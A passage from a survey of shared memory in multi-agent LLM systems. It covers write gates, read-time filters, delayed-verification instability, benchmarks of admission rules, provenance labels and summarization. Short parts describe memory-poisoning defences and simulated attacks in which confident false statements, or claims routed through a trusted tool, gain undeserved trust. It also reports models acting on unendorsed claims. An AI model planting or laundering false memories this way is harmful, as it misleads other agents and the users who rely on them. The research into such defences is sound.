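A system can also store every entry and judge it each time an agent retrieves it. Zahn and Chana compared their gate with a filter of this kind, modeled on Self-RAG. When the store was offered eight wrong entries for each correct one, accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the gate but fell to zero with the filter. Each result came from a single run. In another comparison the filter was only 6.2 points behind, so its failure depended on the number of wrong entries.

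A filter can't help if wrong entries have crowded the correct one out of the search results. A gate can prevent this by keeping wrong entries out of the searchable store, if it detects them.

Unlike a check before writing, a check when an agent reads an entry can catch information that has gone out of date since it was written. The agent reading the entry also knows how much depends on it being correct. It may not need to recheck a figure for a test of three products, but should recheck the same figure before an overnight job.

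Whether a gate or a filter takes less work depends on how often agents read each entry. A gate checks an entry once, even if no agent ever reads it, while a filter checks it again at every retrieval. Zahn and Chana's gate matched the filter's accuracy at one-ninth of the cost per query. In a store like the AI Village's, where much of the writing goes unread, some of the gate's checks would be wasted.

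Zhang and Li's gate took 0.26 to 0.36 seconds per fact with five questions. A version that read the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" in one pass took less than 0.03 seconds. This faster version did as well as the five-question gate or better on the artificial texts, but worse on the long conversations. MemGuard added 5 to 15 seconds and 1,000 to 2,500 tokens per task compared with an agent without memory. It still used fewer tokens and less time than the other memory methods because its agents finished in fewer steps.

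### When a correction arrives too late

A team can avoid waiting for a check by letting agents read the entry before the check is finished, but those agents may then build on a false entry. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) argues that a late correction can also cause new errors, even if the verifier is always right about what it checked.

The paper represents an agent's belief as a number, with e for its distance from the truth. In the simplest case, the verifier removes a fraction α of the error that existed δ rounds earlier:

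eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − αeₜ₋δ.

Suppose an estimate has been 100 too high for some time, α is 0.5, and the verifier's information is six rounds old. The first two corrections remove 50 each and make the estimate correct. But the next five still respond to the old error of 100, so they also remove 50 each and leave the estimate 250 too low. The verifier then starts raising the estimate too late, and the swings grow.

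For δ of at least 1, the error dies away only if α is below

sin(π / (2δ + 1)) / sin(δπ / (2δ + 1)).

This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two, 0.445 for three and about 0.24 for six. Without any delay, α could be anything between 0 and 2. The full model adds the influence of neighboring agents:

eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηL)eₜ − ηκeₜ₋δ + ηg.

Here e is a list of the agents' errors, I is the identity matrix, L describes the connections between agents, η is the step size, κ is the strength of correction, and g is the constant pull of faulty agents. The paper splits this equation into independent equations that resemble the simple one, and derives a stability limit for each.

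These limits follow mathematically from the equations, which assume that any two agents influence each other equally. The paper also shows that placing a limited number of verifiers one at a time, each where it helps most, achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction in a particular measure of error. This method does not guarantee the smallest average squared error.

A computer simulation with a less idealized verifier began to oscillate at a strength within 2 percent of the predicted value. The simulation tests the mathematical approximation, but it contained no language models.

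The tests with language models are weaker evidence. Agents debated eight questions with numerical answers while software supplied corrections according to the formula. The first version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* reported that estimates swung past the truth in nearly every run at a delay of six rounds and almost never at a delay of one. The revised version corrects these delays to five rounds and zero. Estimates varied more at the longer delay in five of the six models. These results show that agents can pass on the effects of a correction imposed from outside, but not that ordinary fact-checking follows the same formula.

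The first version also claimed that debates about facts were immune to the effect, and that equal delays in communication and verification were the worst case. The revision calls the factual results inconclusive and drops the claim that equal delays are always worst.

In a shared memory, the danger depends on whether a correction gives the right value or a change to the current one. If two late checks each correct the limit from 600 to 60, the second does no harm. If each instead adds an instruction for agents to cut their current request rate by 90 percent, the first lowers the rate from 600 to 60 a minute and the second lowers it to 6.

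## How admission rules fare in a team of agents

Most tests of write gates use a fixed list of claims. In a team, each decision affects the next, because agents that read an admitted claim may restate it and submit it again. Li and colleagues built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, a six-agent test bed, to compare admission rules under these conditions, and published the results as a preprint in September 2026.

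### A team whose sources are known

A script determines which agent receives which document in each of a run's six rounds, and which documents are copied from others. In round 2 of one script, one agent receives a document naming Petra Kyle as the new head of an invented county board, and another agent receives a document naming Maro Dain. In round 4, a third agent receives an official record that confirms Kyle.

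In each round, agents read their documents and the store, then propose claims and list the documents and entries each claim is based on. The admission rule is given the claim, the documents it cites and the store's current entries, but not the script's record of who copied whom. At the end, an agent called the consumer answers a question using only the store.

The researchers ran 100 scripts with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, one model played the whole team and the consumer. The 60 basic scripts covered agreement between agents, conflicts like the one over the county board, and facts that need background from an earlier document. In the other 40, one agent received two documents at once, and the second copied, reworded or independently supported the first.

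Because the scripts are fiction, the researchers know which claims are true, and no model could have learned the answers in training. For the same reason, the results show how the rules compare on these scripts but not how often real teams store false claims. Claude Opus 5 graded whether each claim asserted the true version, the false version or neither. It agreed with each of two human graders on about 87 percent of a sample of 120 claims.

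### How much a true entry helps

In 553 probes, the consumer accepted nearly every uncontested false entry. Its instructions encouraged this by describing the store as "vetted beliefs" and telling it to use nothing else. It could answer "unknown", and did so in all 1,551 probes where the rule had admitted nothing. An agent that can open a link or query a server might accept fewer false entries.

The table shows how often the consumer gave only the false answer, depending on what the store held.

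| False entries in the store | Without a true entry | With a true entry |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98% of 553 probes | 15% of 160 probes |
| Two | 95% of 22 | 0% of 8 |
| Three or more | 89% of 57 | 42% of 24 |

A true entry alongside a single false one made a large difference, though the consumer gave both answers in 46 of those 160 probes. Counting those 46, the false answer appeared in 60 percent of Qwen's responses, 43 percent of Gemma's, 33 percent of Llama's and 16 percent of Claude's. When nothing contradicted the false entry, the models behaved almost identically.

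A true entry protected the consumer less when the store held three or more false ones, but these groups are too small to show how quickly the protection fades. All the probes with both true and false entries came from scripts in which an official record confirmed the truth. A reader may prefer an officially confirmed entry more readily than one agent's unexplained measurement of 60.

### Eight rules compared

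Of the two simplest rules, one admits every claim and the other admits none. Majority voting is lenient here because one supporting document is enough if nothing visible contradicts the claim. Under another rule, a language model decides. The source-type rule, which the paper calls governance, requires a recent document from an authoritative source, such as an official register, and no contradiction.

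The remaining three rules are meant to discount copies. One merges near-identical documents and then requires two separate sources. Another uses the copy-detection method that Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava developed for databases. The third sends a claim for review if its support is correlated.

The table gives percentages for Claude Opus 5, with the range of false answers across all four models in the last column. It omits the rule that admits nothing.

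| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Correct final answers | False final answers | False answers, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 | 100 | 73 | 44 | 32–47 |
| Majority vote | 67.2 | 52.9 | 62 | 41 | 34–45 |
| Model as judge | 47.3 | 43.5 | 40 | 19 | 19–45 |
| Source type | 12.0 | 34.8 | 60 | 6 | 6–9 |
| Two separate sources | 25.0 | 10.8 | 17 | 14 | 11–18 |
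| Copy detection | 26.0 | 11.1 | 15 | 12 | 11–18 |
| Review correlated claims | 33.3 | 10.8 | 13 | 15 | 11–18 |

The three rules that discount copies admitted a smaller share of true claims than of false ones. In the 60 basic scripts, they admitted nothing with any model. Some of those scripts gave a second agent separate support for the claim, but the rules used only the documents each claim cited, and an agent could probably cite only its own documents. The researchers also presumed that this support was independent because the citations differed. In the catalogue example, a rule like this would keep out A's note, but also the first measurement of 60.

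Majority voting with Llama shows why a high rejection rate can mislead. The rule rejected 89 percent of false claims, but the consumer gave the false answer in 45 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent when every claim was admitted. When every claim was admitted, Llama's agents made about seven false claims per script, mostly restatements without a citation, while agents using the other models made fewer than one. If one version of a false claim gets in, rejecting the other six does little to protect the consumer.

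The models that acted as judges were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Qwen admitted every false claim, and Gemma admitted 98.8 percent of them. Llama and Claude were stricter, but each admitted true and false claims at about the same rate. Llama admitted 32.5 percent of false claims and 32.3 percent of true ones. Its strictness still helped, as false answers fell from 47 to 22 percent and correct ones rose from 68 to 78 percent. With Claude, though, correct answers fell from 73 to 40 percent.

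Claude was also cautious in a separate test on 400 fixed cases, where the benchmark defines the right decision for each claim. It wrongly admitted 7.7 percent of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 22.8 to 28.5 percent for the other models. But it kept 54 percent of all claims private and matched the benchmark's decision less often than any other model. Two small classifiers trained on similar cases matched it about 65 percent of the time, compared with 36.8 percent for the best handwritten rule. The classifiers were given all the evidence for each case, which a gate that decides claim by claim does not have.

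The source-type rule did best overall, but it did well only where an authoritative document existed. Its final answers were correct in 90 percent of the scripts about agreement and conflict, and in none of the scripts that required background from an earlier document.

### Mem0 and A-MemGuard

Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published systems. One is Mem0, a memory store designed to remove redundancy as it writes (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, *Mem0*, 2025). A language model compares each new fact with the ten most similar stored ones, then adds the fact, updates an existing entry, deletes an entry that the fact contradicts, or does nothing.

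When the rule admitted everything, replacing the benchmark's own store with Mem0 hardly changed the share of false answers, which was 32 to 51 percent across the four models with Mem0 and 32 to 47 percent with the benchmark's store. Mem0 merged many entries, including 86 percent of those admitted in Llama's runs, but mostly it merged new false claims into false entries it already held. When the source-type rule screened the claims first, false answers fell to between 6 and 9 percent, as they did with the benchmark's store.

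*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against planted memories. The system retrieves several related memories, has the agent reason from each one separately, and flags any line of reasoning that departs from the rest. This assumes that most of the memories are sound. It also stores the flagged reasoning as a lesson so that the agent can avoid repeating it.

Li and colleagues used only the consistency check and applied it when agents submitted claims. It compared each claim with its cited documents and the five most similar entries. The check rejected 18 percent of Llama's false claims and at most 1 percent of the other models'. With Claude, it rejected no false claims but about a third of the true ones. The false claims came with documents that supported them, so there was no inconsistency to find. Wei and colleagues found that A-MemGuard reduced successful attacks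 by more than 95 percent, which is compatible with this result because A-MemGuard was built for a different problem.

### Copies in different words

The scripts with two documents test whether a rule can detect copying. In the cases below, the claim is false and the second document copies or rewords the first. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with a false answer, with results from the models combined.

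| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority vote | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Model as judge | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| Source type | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Two separate sources | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Copy detection | 0 | 65 | 72 |
| Review correlated claims | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Two separate sources, matched by meaning | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Two separate sources, copying known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

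The three rules that discount copies compared the documents' wording, so they blocked exact copies but missed most reworded ones. The source-type rule relied on the documents' labels and could not detect copying. It blocked both kinds of copy when neither document was labelled as official, but usually admitted the claim when the reworded copy was labelled as an official register.

Matching by meaning treats two documents as copies if each implies the other. It worked much better than comparing words, though it was tried only with Qwen and Claude. Like merging by similarity, it could wrongly treat two agents' separate tests of the server as copies.

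### When the rule knows every copy

For the last row of the table, the researchers ran the rule with Qwen and Claude and gave it the script's own record of copying, which no real rule could have. This version rejected every exact or reworded copy, but also rejected true claims whenever both documents had the same origin.

The researchers then gave the rule a false claim supported by a second, independent document. The rule admitted the claim in 19 of 20 runs, and it admitted true claims with the same kind of support in 18 of 20. Knowing that two sources are independent prevents double counting, but both can still be wrong. If another agent in the catalogue team found 600 on an outdated forum page that had not copied the supplier's page, this rule would accept the figure. The source-type rule also admitted the false claim in 19 of 20 runs, because the second document was labelled as an official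 record.

Each combination of rule, model and document type covers only ten scripts, and Li and colleagues report no significance tests for the live results. A difference of one or two runs therefore means little, but the gap between exact and reworded copies is much larger.

### When agents stop reading the store

Lin and colleagues argue that errors in shared memory reinforce themselves because a team writes its wrong conclusions back as new evidence. Li and colleagues tested part of this idea by running the 60 basic scripts with and without letting agents read the store. In both versions, the rule admitted everything and the consumer could still read the store.

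| Measure | Claude, reading on | Claude, reading off | Qwen, reading on | Qwen, reading off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per script | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Claims that cited a stored entry | 189 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False claims per script | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False entries written, all scripts | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Runs with a false entry in the store | 42% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| False final answers | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

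Without access to the store, Claude's agents made about three quarters fewer claims, but the team wrote only one fewer false entry. The differences in final answers amount to two or three runs out of 60. The false claims came from the agents' documents, and the rule admitted them the first time an agent proposed them, usually in the first two rounds, so restating them later could not make the rule more likely to admit them.

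Li and colleagues conclude that by reading the shared memory and writing back to it, agents added agreement to false claims already there. Judging by the paper's counts, they probably added little agreement. When Claude's agents could read the memory, they made about 500 claims, of which 28 asserted the false version, 119 asserted the true one, and about 350 asserted neither. Many of those 350 were probably hedges or comments about the sources.

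Write-back may still be harmful, because the study left several conditions untested. Li and colleagues note that they did not test whether restatements help false claims pass rules that count support, which is where one would expect them to matter. They also left out Llama, the model whose agents restated false claims most. In Li, Yao and colleagues' study of memory echo, old claims crowded a correction out of the search results, but the scripts here lasted only six rounds, so the stores probably stayed too small for that to happen. None of the rules ever removed an entry, so all 1,695 false entries admitted during the study stayed in place, and the study cannot show whether restatements make an error harder to remove.

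### Sending doubtful claims to people

*When Not to Write Memory*, a workshop paper by Qi, Xu and Li (2026), presents both the rule that sends correlated claims to review and a more elaborate rule called GovMem. GovMem groups similar observations into one proposed entry and keeps a record of where each came from. It then estimates how much independent support they provide. Observations that share a prompt, a tool, an earlier event or intermediate text do not count separately. After looking for counterevidence and checking where the claim applies, GovMem promotes the entry, rejects it or asks a person to review it.

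On generated test cases, 59.7 percent of the entries promoted for being repeated often were false, as were 62.5 percent of those promoted based on the number of distinct sources. Of the entries GovMem promoted, 4.0 percent were false. GovMem still promoted 96 percent of the valid entries, and it sent 15.1 percent of all candidates to review. The researchers built these cases around the same signals that GovMem uses, so real logs are a harder test.

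The next test used 120 possible entries taken from 79 logs and some reports from the researchers' own project. People judged an entry safe to write to memory only if its support was independent or verified, its scope was clear and no strong counterexample was visible. The table shows the results for five admission rules, in percent.

| Rule | Unsafe, of entries promoted | Safe entries promoted | Candidates sent to review |
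|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent repetition | 44.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Source and scope check | 37.1 | 98.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7 | 97.0 | 37.5 |
| Review correlated claims | 3.3 | 88.1 | 49.2 |
| GovMem's dependency-aware rule | 3.2 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

GovMem achieved its low error rate by leaving most decisions to people. The simpler rule sent every candidate without independent support to review. It was almost as safe, promoted about twice as many of the safe entries and needed less review. On the 35 candidates held out from development, 11.1 percent of GovMem's promotions were unsafe, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 37.5 percent.

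In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the simpler rule admitted only 11 percent of Claude's true claims. The two results differ partly because independent support was common among Qi and colleagues' candidates, while most claims in the benchmark cited a single document. The amount of useful information a rule keeps out therefore depends heavily on how often agents cite more than one source.

GovMem did much worse on logs from outside the project. The researchers collected 361 candidates from the public logs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and had people review 133 of them. These included 72 that the dependency-aware rule had promoted and 11 that had passed a stricter check for verification. The reviewers judged none safe to promote automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. The supposed verification was often standard output from a testing program, a list of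 files or the agent's own account of its debugging.

Apart from the 11 that had passed the stricter check, the researchers chose candidates that looked suspicious or borderline, so the result does not mean that coding logs contain no useful memories. The reviewers also found the task difficult. Two people working separately gave the same label to only 59 percent of the candidates, although they mostly disagreed about whether to reject an entry or review it further, and no candidate received a "yes" from both.

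Qi and colleagues also prepared 35 tasks to test whether a false memory changes a later agent's judgment, but did not run them. Li and colleagues measured what a later agent does with a false entry, though only in fictional scripts. Neither group traced a false claim from a real agent's log to another agent's mistake.

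## Labels for source and certainty

Many true claims have only one source, so a write gate that rejects single-source claims keeps useful information out of the store. A store can instead admit a claim with a label that records its source and how well founded it is. Readers can then decide how much to rely on the claim, provided that the label is correct, survives later rewriting and affects what they do.

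### The rate limit with and without labels

After the routine summary, the catalogue team's entry contains only the sentence "The API allows 600 requests a minute." Agent B can accept or ignore the figure, but the entry gives no grounds for either. The table shows labels the entry could have included.

| Field | Value | What B can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Agent A | See whether two entries have the same author |
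| Time | September 14, 9:05 p.m. | Prefer a later test of the server |
| Original source | Supplier's documentation page, undated, with a link | Open the page, or look for a newer one |
| Method | Inferred: the page gives 10 requests a second, and A multiplied by 60 | Notice that A never tested the server, and that a limit for one second may not hold for a whole minute |
| Confidence | 0.7, A's own estimate | Weigh the risk against the cost of a quick test |
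| Scope | Catalogue API, account type unknown | Check which account the team has |
| Status | Hypothesis | Start slowly until someone confirms the figure |

The method field separates what an agent observed from what it inferred or heard from another agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that an agent needs this information because it should treat a first-hand observation differently from an untrusted agent's claim.

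The fields for writer, time, source and method stay true because they describe how the entry came about, but confidence and status need updating whenever the evidence changes.

### Tying each claim to a passage

A store can require every claim to point to a source. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe MEMIR, a format that sorts the contents of a memory into types, which they call atoms. Spans are word-for-word passages from past conversations. Cues, such as names and dates, help a search find the right passages. Claims are statements that a language model writes from the passages, and only claims can serve as facts. Every claim or cue x must satisfy

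∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S,

where S is the set of all spans and sup(x) is the set of spans that support x. A claim therefore needs at least one passage behind it, and it can't rest on another claim instead.

When a search finds a passage or a cue, the system follows its links to a claim and discards the result if no claim is linked. The answering model then receives a few claims with their passages and dates, and is instructed to report insufficient evidence if these don't answer the question.

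In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, MEMIR scored an average of 48.3 out of 100 on 400 questions about conversations of 100,000 tokens each. The best of five other memory systems scored 40.7. MEMIR still handled most questions about contradictions poorly, scoring 32.3 on them, compared with 20.6 for the next best system.

The rule ensures that a passage exists, but not that it is true or supports the claim. A's note would satisfy the rule by pointing to the old documentation page. An entry that points to C's "confirmed: 600" would also satisfy it if messages between agents count as passages.

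### Fresh, stale, uncertain and contradicted

Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from 2024, had a ledger that separated the facts given in a task from guesses and from facts to look up. Such a ledger shows a fact's status when an agent wrote it down, but the fact may change later.

*WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsMem, a memory system for household robots that records whether the robot saw something itself or heard about it from a person. ObsMem also gives each fact one of four states, based on the first condition in this table that applies.

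| State | Condition |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | There is evidence against the fact |
| Uncertain | Since the last confirmation, many events could have changed the fact, or fewer events involving several people |
| Stale | At least one event could have changed the fact, or the robot only heard about it |
| Fresh | The robot saw it, and no event since then could have changed it |

If Bob reports that the laptop is on the sofa, the fact is stale from the start, but if the robot puts the laptop there itself, the fact stays fresh until something happens that might have moved the laptop.

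On 310 questions about simulated households, ObsMem scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for the next best system. In a smaller test of the four states, with 62 questions, ObsMem's score fell from 0.70 to 0.65 when it had no access to the states. On questions about things the robot could not know until it saw them, the score fell from 0.28 to zero, but there were only six of these questions.

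The rule would treat A's note as stale, which is a useful warning. It would work less well for an agent's own measurement of 60. If the supplier changed the limit without announcing it, the store would contain no event for the rule to count, and the rule would still treat the measurement as fresh. If another agent read the old page again and stored 600, the rule would treat the correct measurement as contradicted.

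### Storing a probability

A memory can keep several possible answers, each with a number for how certain it is. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets several timeouts from an API and stores "API X failed". Later agents avoid the API, so they never find out that it was only busy. The paper's system, BeliefMem, would keep both explanations, that the API failed and that it was busy, so that an agent has a reason to try again.

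When a new observation supports an answer whose current value is p, the value becomes

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99),

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as judged by a language model. The cap of 0.99 prevents certainty. If an observation supports a different answer to the same question, p drops to 0.25.

The formula has two problems when applied to the rate limit. First, repetition can raise a value without new evidence. Suppose A's note enters at 0.7 and the system counts B's plan and C's confirmation as new observations of strength 0.7. The value for 600 rises to 0.91 and then to 0.97, although all three entries are based on one old page. Second, the newest answer always ends up with the highest value, whatever the quality of the evidence. If an agent then measures 60, the value for 600 drops to 0.25, but if another agent repeats 600 with the same strength, the value for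 600 rises to 0.78 and the value for 60 falls to 0.25.

BeliefMem also raises any value below 0.7 to 0.7 when it first stores an answer, so even a weak guess looks fairly likely. Liao and colleagues state that the values are a model's confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities, so answers stored at 0.7 need not be right 70 percent of the time. An agent that reads "0.7" can't infer this from the number alone.

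BeliefMem nevertheless did well on ALFWorld's household tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed with different versions of it.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 |
| All answers shown, without their values | 51.8 |
| New evidence never merged, values never updated | 40.8 |
| Only the likeliest answer kept | 28.7 |

Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows came from keeping the alternatives, even without numbers. But the bottom row probably makes ordinary memory look worse than it is, since ReadAgent, an existing system that stores no probabilities, completed 54.0 percent. The version without updates also stored each observation as a separate entry, so its low score can't be attributed to outdated numbers alone.

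*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar benefit from representing what an agent does not know. Agents that received estimates of where unseen objects might be did better than agents that received only a record of what they had seen.

### When probabilities help

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested another such system, Nous, and found that probabilities help only if the system can tell reliable observations from unreliable ones. In Nous, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. An observation of reliability r gives weight r to the answer it reports and divides the remaining 1 − r among the other answers. If the only possible limits are 60 and 600, a report of 600 multiplies the odds of 600 by r/(1 − r).

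When every observation has the same r, the calculation adds little. On 385 questions about long conversations, Singh replaced it with a rule that kept the newest value. Word overlap with the correct answers hardly changed (36.8 with the calculation, 36.3 without), and a language model rated the simpler rule's answers slightly higher. The conversations rarely contained contradictory or unreliable statements.

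Singh then had a model estimate reliability from wording, so that "I think" lowered the estimate and "confirmed" raised it. In 60 invented scenarios with changing or conflicting facts, the confidently worded statements were usually the true ones. When they were, Nous found the current value every time. Keeping the newest value worked 67 percent of the time, and a language model that read all the statements was right 90 percent of the time. Nous was never right in the scenarios where the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant.

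### How a remark becomes a plain fact

Labels can disappear when a language model rewrites notes for storage. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied what happens to claims from sources that cannot speak for the user. They built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. The user states the claim in one history, while in the other it comes from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's suggestion, and the user never endorses it.

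The researchers use the term *authority collapse* for cases where a memory keeps a claim but loses the source information that limits how agents may use it. For example, a report about the user becomes a fact about the user, or an assistant's suggestion becomes the user's decision. The claim may still be true, but an agent may now act on it without asking.

Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing systems such as Mem0 and Letta. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. In the other one, the model stored none of the unendorsed claims. The first row of the table gives the average over all 49 combinations, as a percentage of unendorsed claims. The other rows give the results when the researchers varied one simple set of instructions.

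| Instructions | Stored as plain fact | Stored with source or doubt intact | Not stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven sets | 17.8 | 8.2 | 74.0 |
| Simple: keep what is durable and useful | 21.6 | 3.7 | 74.7 |
| Simple, and keep this claim | 55.8 | 27.7 | 16.5 |
| Simple, and keep this claim with its source and any doubt | 9.9 | 72.6 | 17.5 |

A model may turn a low share of claims into plain facts because it stores few claims. GPT-5.5 turned only 5.2 percent of the unendorsed claims into plain facts, but it left out 89 percent of them. Asking for the source had a clearer benefit. Among the claims that models stored, 67 percent became plain facts when the instructions did not ask for the source, and 12 percent when they did.

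### Which hedges survive compression

The form of a hedge also affects whether it lasts. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared two ways of writing the same doubt. For A's note, one would be a bracketed aside, "The limit is 600 (per an old page; unconfirmed)". The other would put the source and the certainty on separate lines labeled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. Kwon wrote 60 claims in both forms and mixed each with seven other notes. A model then compressed all eight into a total of either 25 or 12 words. Another model call, without access to the original, judged whether the compressed text presented the claim as established, qualified it or left it out.

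With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt remained in 30 percent of the trials with labelled fields and 14 percent of those with asides. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56 and 41 percent. Before testing 60 more claims on Haiku, Kwon published a prediction and a rule for judging it. In that test, the difference between labelled fields and asides was again almost 16 percentage points.

Part of the difference came from fewer hedged claims being stored as facts. At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28 percent of claims as plain facts when the hedges were asides, and 11 percent when they were in labelled fields. At looser limits the effect was small. Both models date from 2025, and models of the same family did most of the scoring, although Kwon also read 50 results and found a difference in the same direction.

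Kwon then varied the form of the note. Labels helped both models, by 10 and 13 points. Lengthening the note with a sentence that gave no information about source or certainty helped neither. Writing the doubt as a full sentence, such as "This came from an old page", helped Haiku by 12.5 points compared with a clipped version, but made almost no difference to Sonnet. Overall, Kwon could not detect a difference between full sentences and labelled fields. Fields are easier to check, however, because a program can reject an entry if its source names a speaker but the SOURCE field is empty.

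In a small pilot, a model restored lost hedges in eight of ten notes before compression, usually by adding an aside, but the next compression undid the repairs. Three of the six claims for which labelled fields did worst had conflicting sources, which did not fit neatly into a single SOURCE field. In the catalogue store, an entry with one agent's measurement of 60 and another's reading of 600 would need a field for each.

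### Do agents act on the labels?

Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving each of their seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it, such as updating the user's profile. Acting on the claim was correct if the claim came from the user and prohibited otherwise. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the models acted on the claim.

| What the model saw | Took prohibited action | Took permitted action |
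|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Claim with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Claim with its source described in the text | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| Claim with a separate authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| Source in the text and separate label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

The general warning made the models act less often in both cases, so it did not help them tell good claims from bad. Describing the source helped, but the models still took the prohibited action 40.5 percent of the time. They often did not use the information they had, like the models that recognized two articles as reports of one clinical trial but still counted the trial twice.

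The separate labels worked far better, perhaps because "unendorsed" is close to an instruction not to act, whereas the model has to infer that from "according to a third party." Even so, GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33 percent of cases with the label alone and 13 percent with the label and the source.

These labels came with the benchmark, but a system can also produce them itself. In a full test, one model picked out the message that supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned the sender's role into a label. This cut prohibited actions from 59 of 350 cases to none, while permitted actions went from 139 to 140. In the 70 cases the researchers had held back from development, prohibited actions fell from ten to none, but 70 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of a few percent.

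A store that holds both facts and decisions needs one label for how well supported an entry is and another for what agents may do with it. The benchmark labels everything from a tool as unendorsed, because a tool can't decide what a user wants. But a tool's response is the best available evidence of the supplier's rate limit, and better than A's confident note.

### When the label itself is wrong

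If the writer controls the label, an overconfident writer gets too much trust. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the model that judged reliability from wording gave them an average reliability score of 0.96. Similar hedged statements got 0.25. This was a simulated attack, but C's honest "confirmed: 600" would probably score well for the same reason.

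Singh's remedy caps the trust that wording can earn:

r = min(provenance, content),

where provenance is a rating of the channel a claim came through and content is the reliability suggested by its wording. Confident wording can no longer raise a claim above the rating of its channel. In simulations, even 50 false statements through a channel rated 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted ones. The protection held for ratings up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

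The formula for two possible answers helps explain this limit. At r = 0.5, an observation multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged. At r = 0.2, it multiplies them by 0.25, so every repetition makes the claim less likely. This is useful when false statements are repeated many times, but it reduces the odds of true statements just as much. When correct information arrived through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 percent to an average of 54 percent.

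The ratings can also be wrong. Singh's tests used ratings that were correct by design, but the source-type rule in Li and colleagues' benchmark usually admitted a false claim once a reworded copy carried an official label. A false claim can also gain a better rating by passing through a trusted tool. When Singh's system gave such claims the tool's rating, the attack succeeded every time. It failed when the claims kept their original source's rating, but Singh only simulated the source tracking this requires.

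Even without an attacker, a guess can gain an undeserved rating when an agent with a good record repeats it. If agent B repeats agent A's guess, the new entry should carry A's rating, not B's. But applying the weakest rating too widely can also block permitted actions. Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the most restrictive label of any source in the same conversation, which cut prohibited actions to 5.1 percent but also reduced permitted ones to 5.1 percent.

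A correct label can also become wrong if nobody updates it. Nous deals with this by letting its values drift toward equal odds over time:

p(t) = λᵗp(0) + (1 − λᵗ)/n,

where n is the number of possible answers and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly confidence fades. With two possible limits and λ = 0.9 per day, a limit held at 0.95 drops to about 0.72 after a week without new evidence. B might then decide to test it again. The drift never came into play in Singh's main test, so there is no evidence yet that it helps.

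An agent that updates a status field should have to record the check that supports the new status. In the catalogue example, C would have changed "hypothesis" to "verified" after reading only A's note. If the field had required the result of a check, such as "server refused the 61st request within a minute", C would have had no result to enter.

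## Summarizing and merging memories

An entry's source label is useful only until something rewrites the entry. In the catalogue example, a routine summary kept the figure of 600 and dropped the link to the old page. Many memory systems consolidate entries this way after every task, and some now do it between sessions.

### Why teams consolidate

An agent that reads its memory at the start of a job must process every token in it, and raw logs grow quickly. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) gave an agent 130,000 tokens of conversation per simulated day. At that rate, a context window of a million tokens fills up within eight days.

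A summary may also apply to new tasks. The log of the catalogue job records thousands of requests to one supplier, but the lesson drawn from it, "measure the limit before choosing the number of workers", applies to any supplier.

A summary has to leave something out. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, describe the choice with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. The aim is to minimize errors on later questions while keeping the summary within a budget of B bits. If Y is the right answer to a later question Q, and B is less than the information about Y in the full history, the chance of error P satisfies

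P ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂N,

where N is the number of possible answers and H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows only the question. Suppose that a team uses 100 suppliers, each with one of 16 equally likely rate limits. The full table takes 400 bits. If an agent needs the whole table but has a 200-bit summary, the formula gives at least a 50 percent chance of an error somewhere in it. (The true chance is close to 100 percent, because the formula gives only a minimum.)

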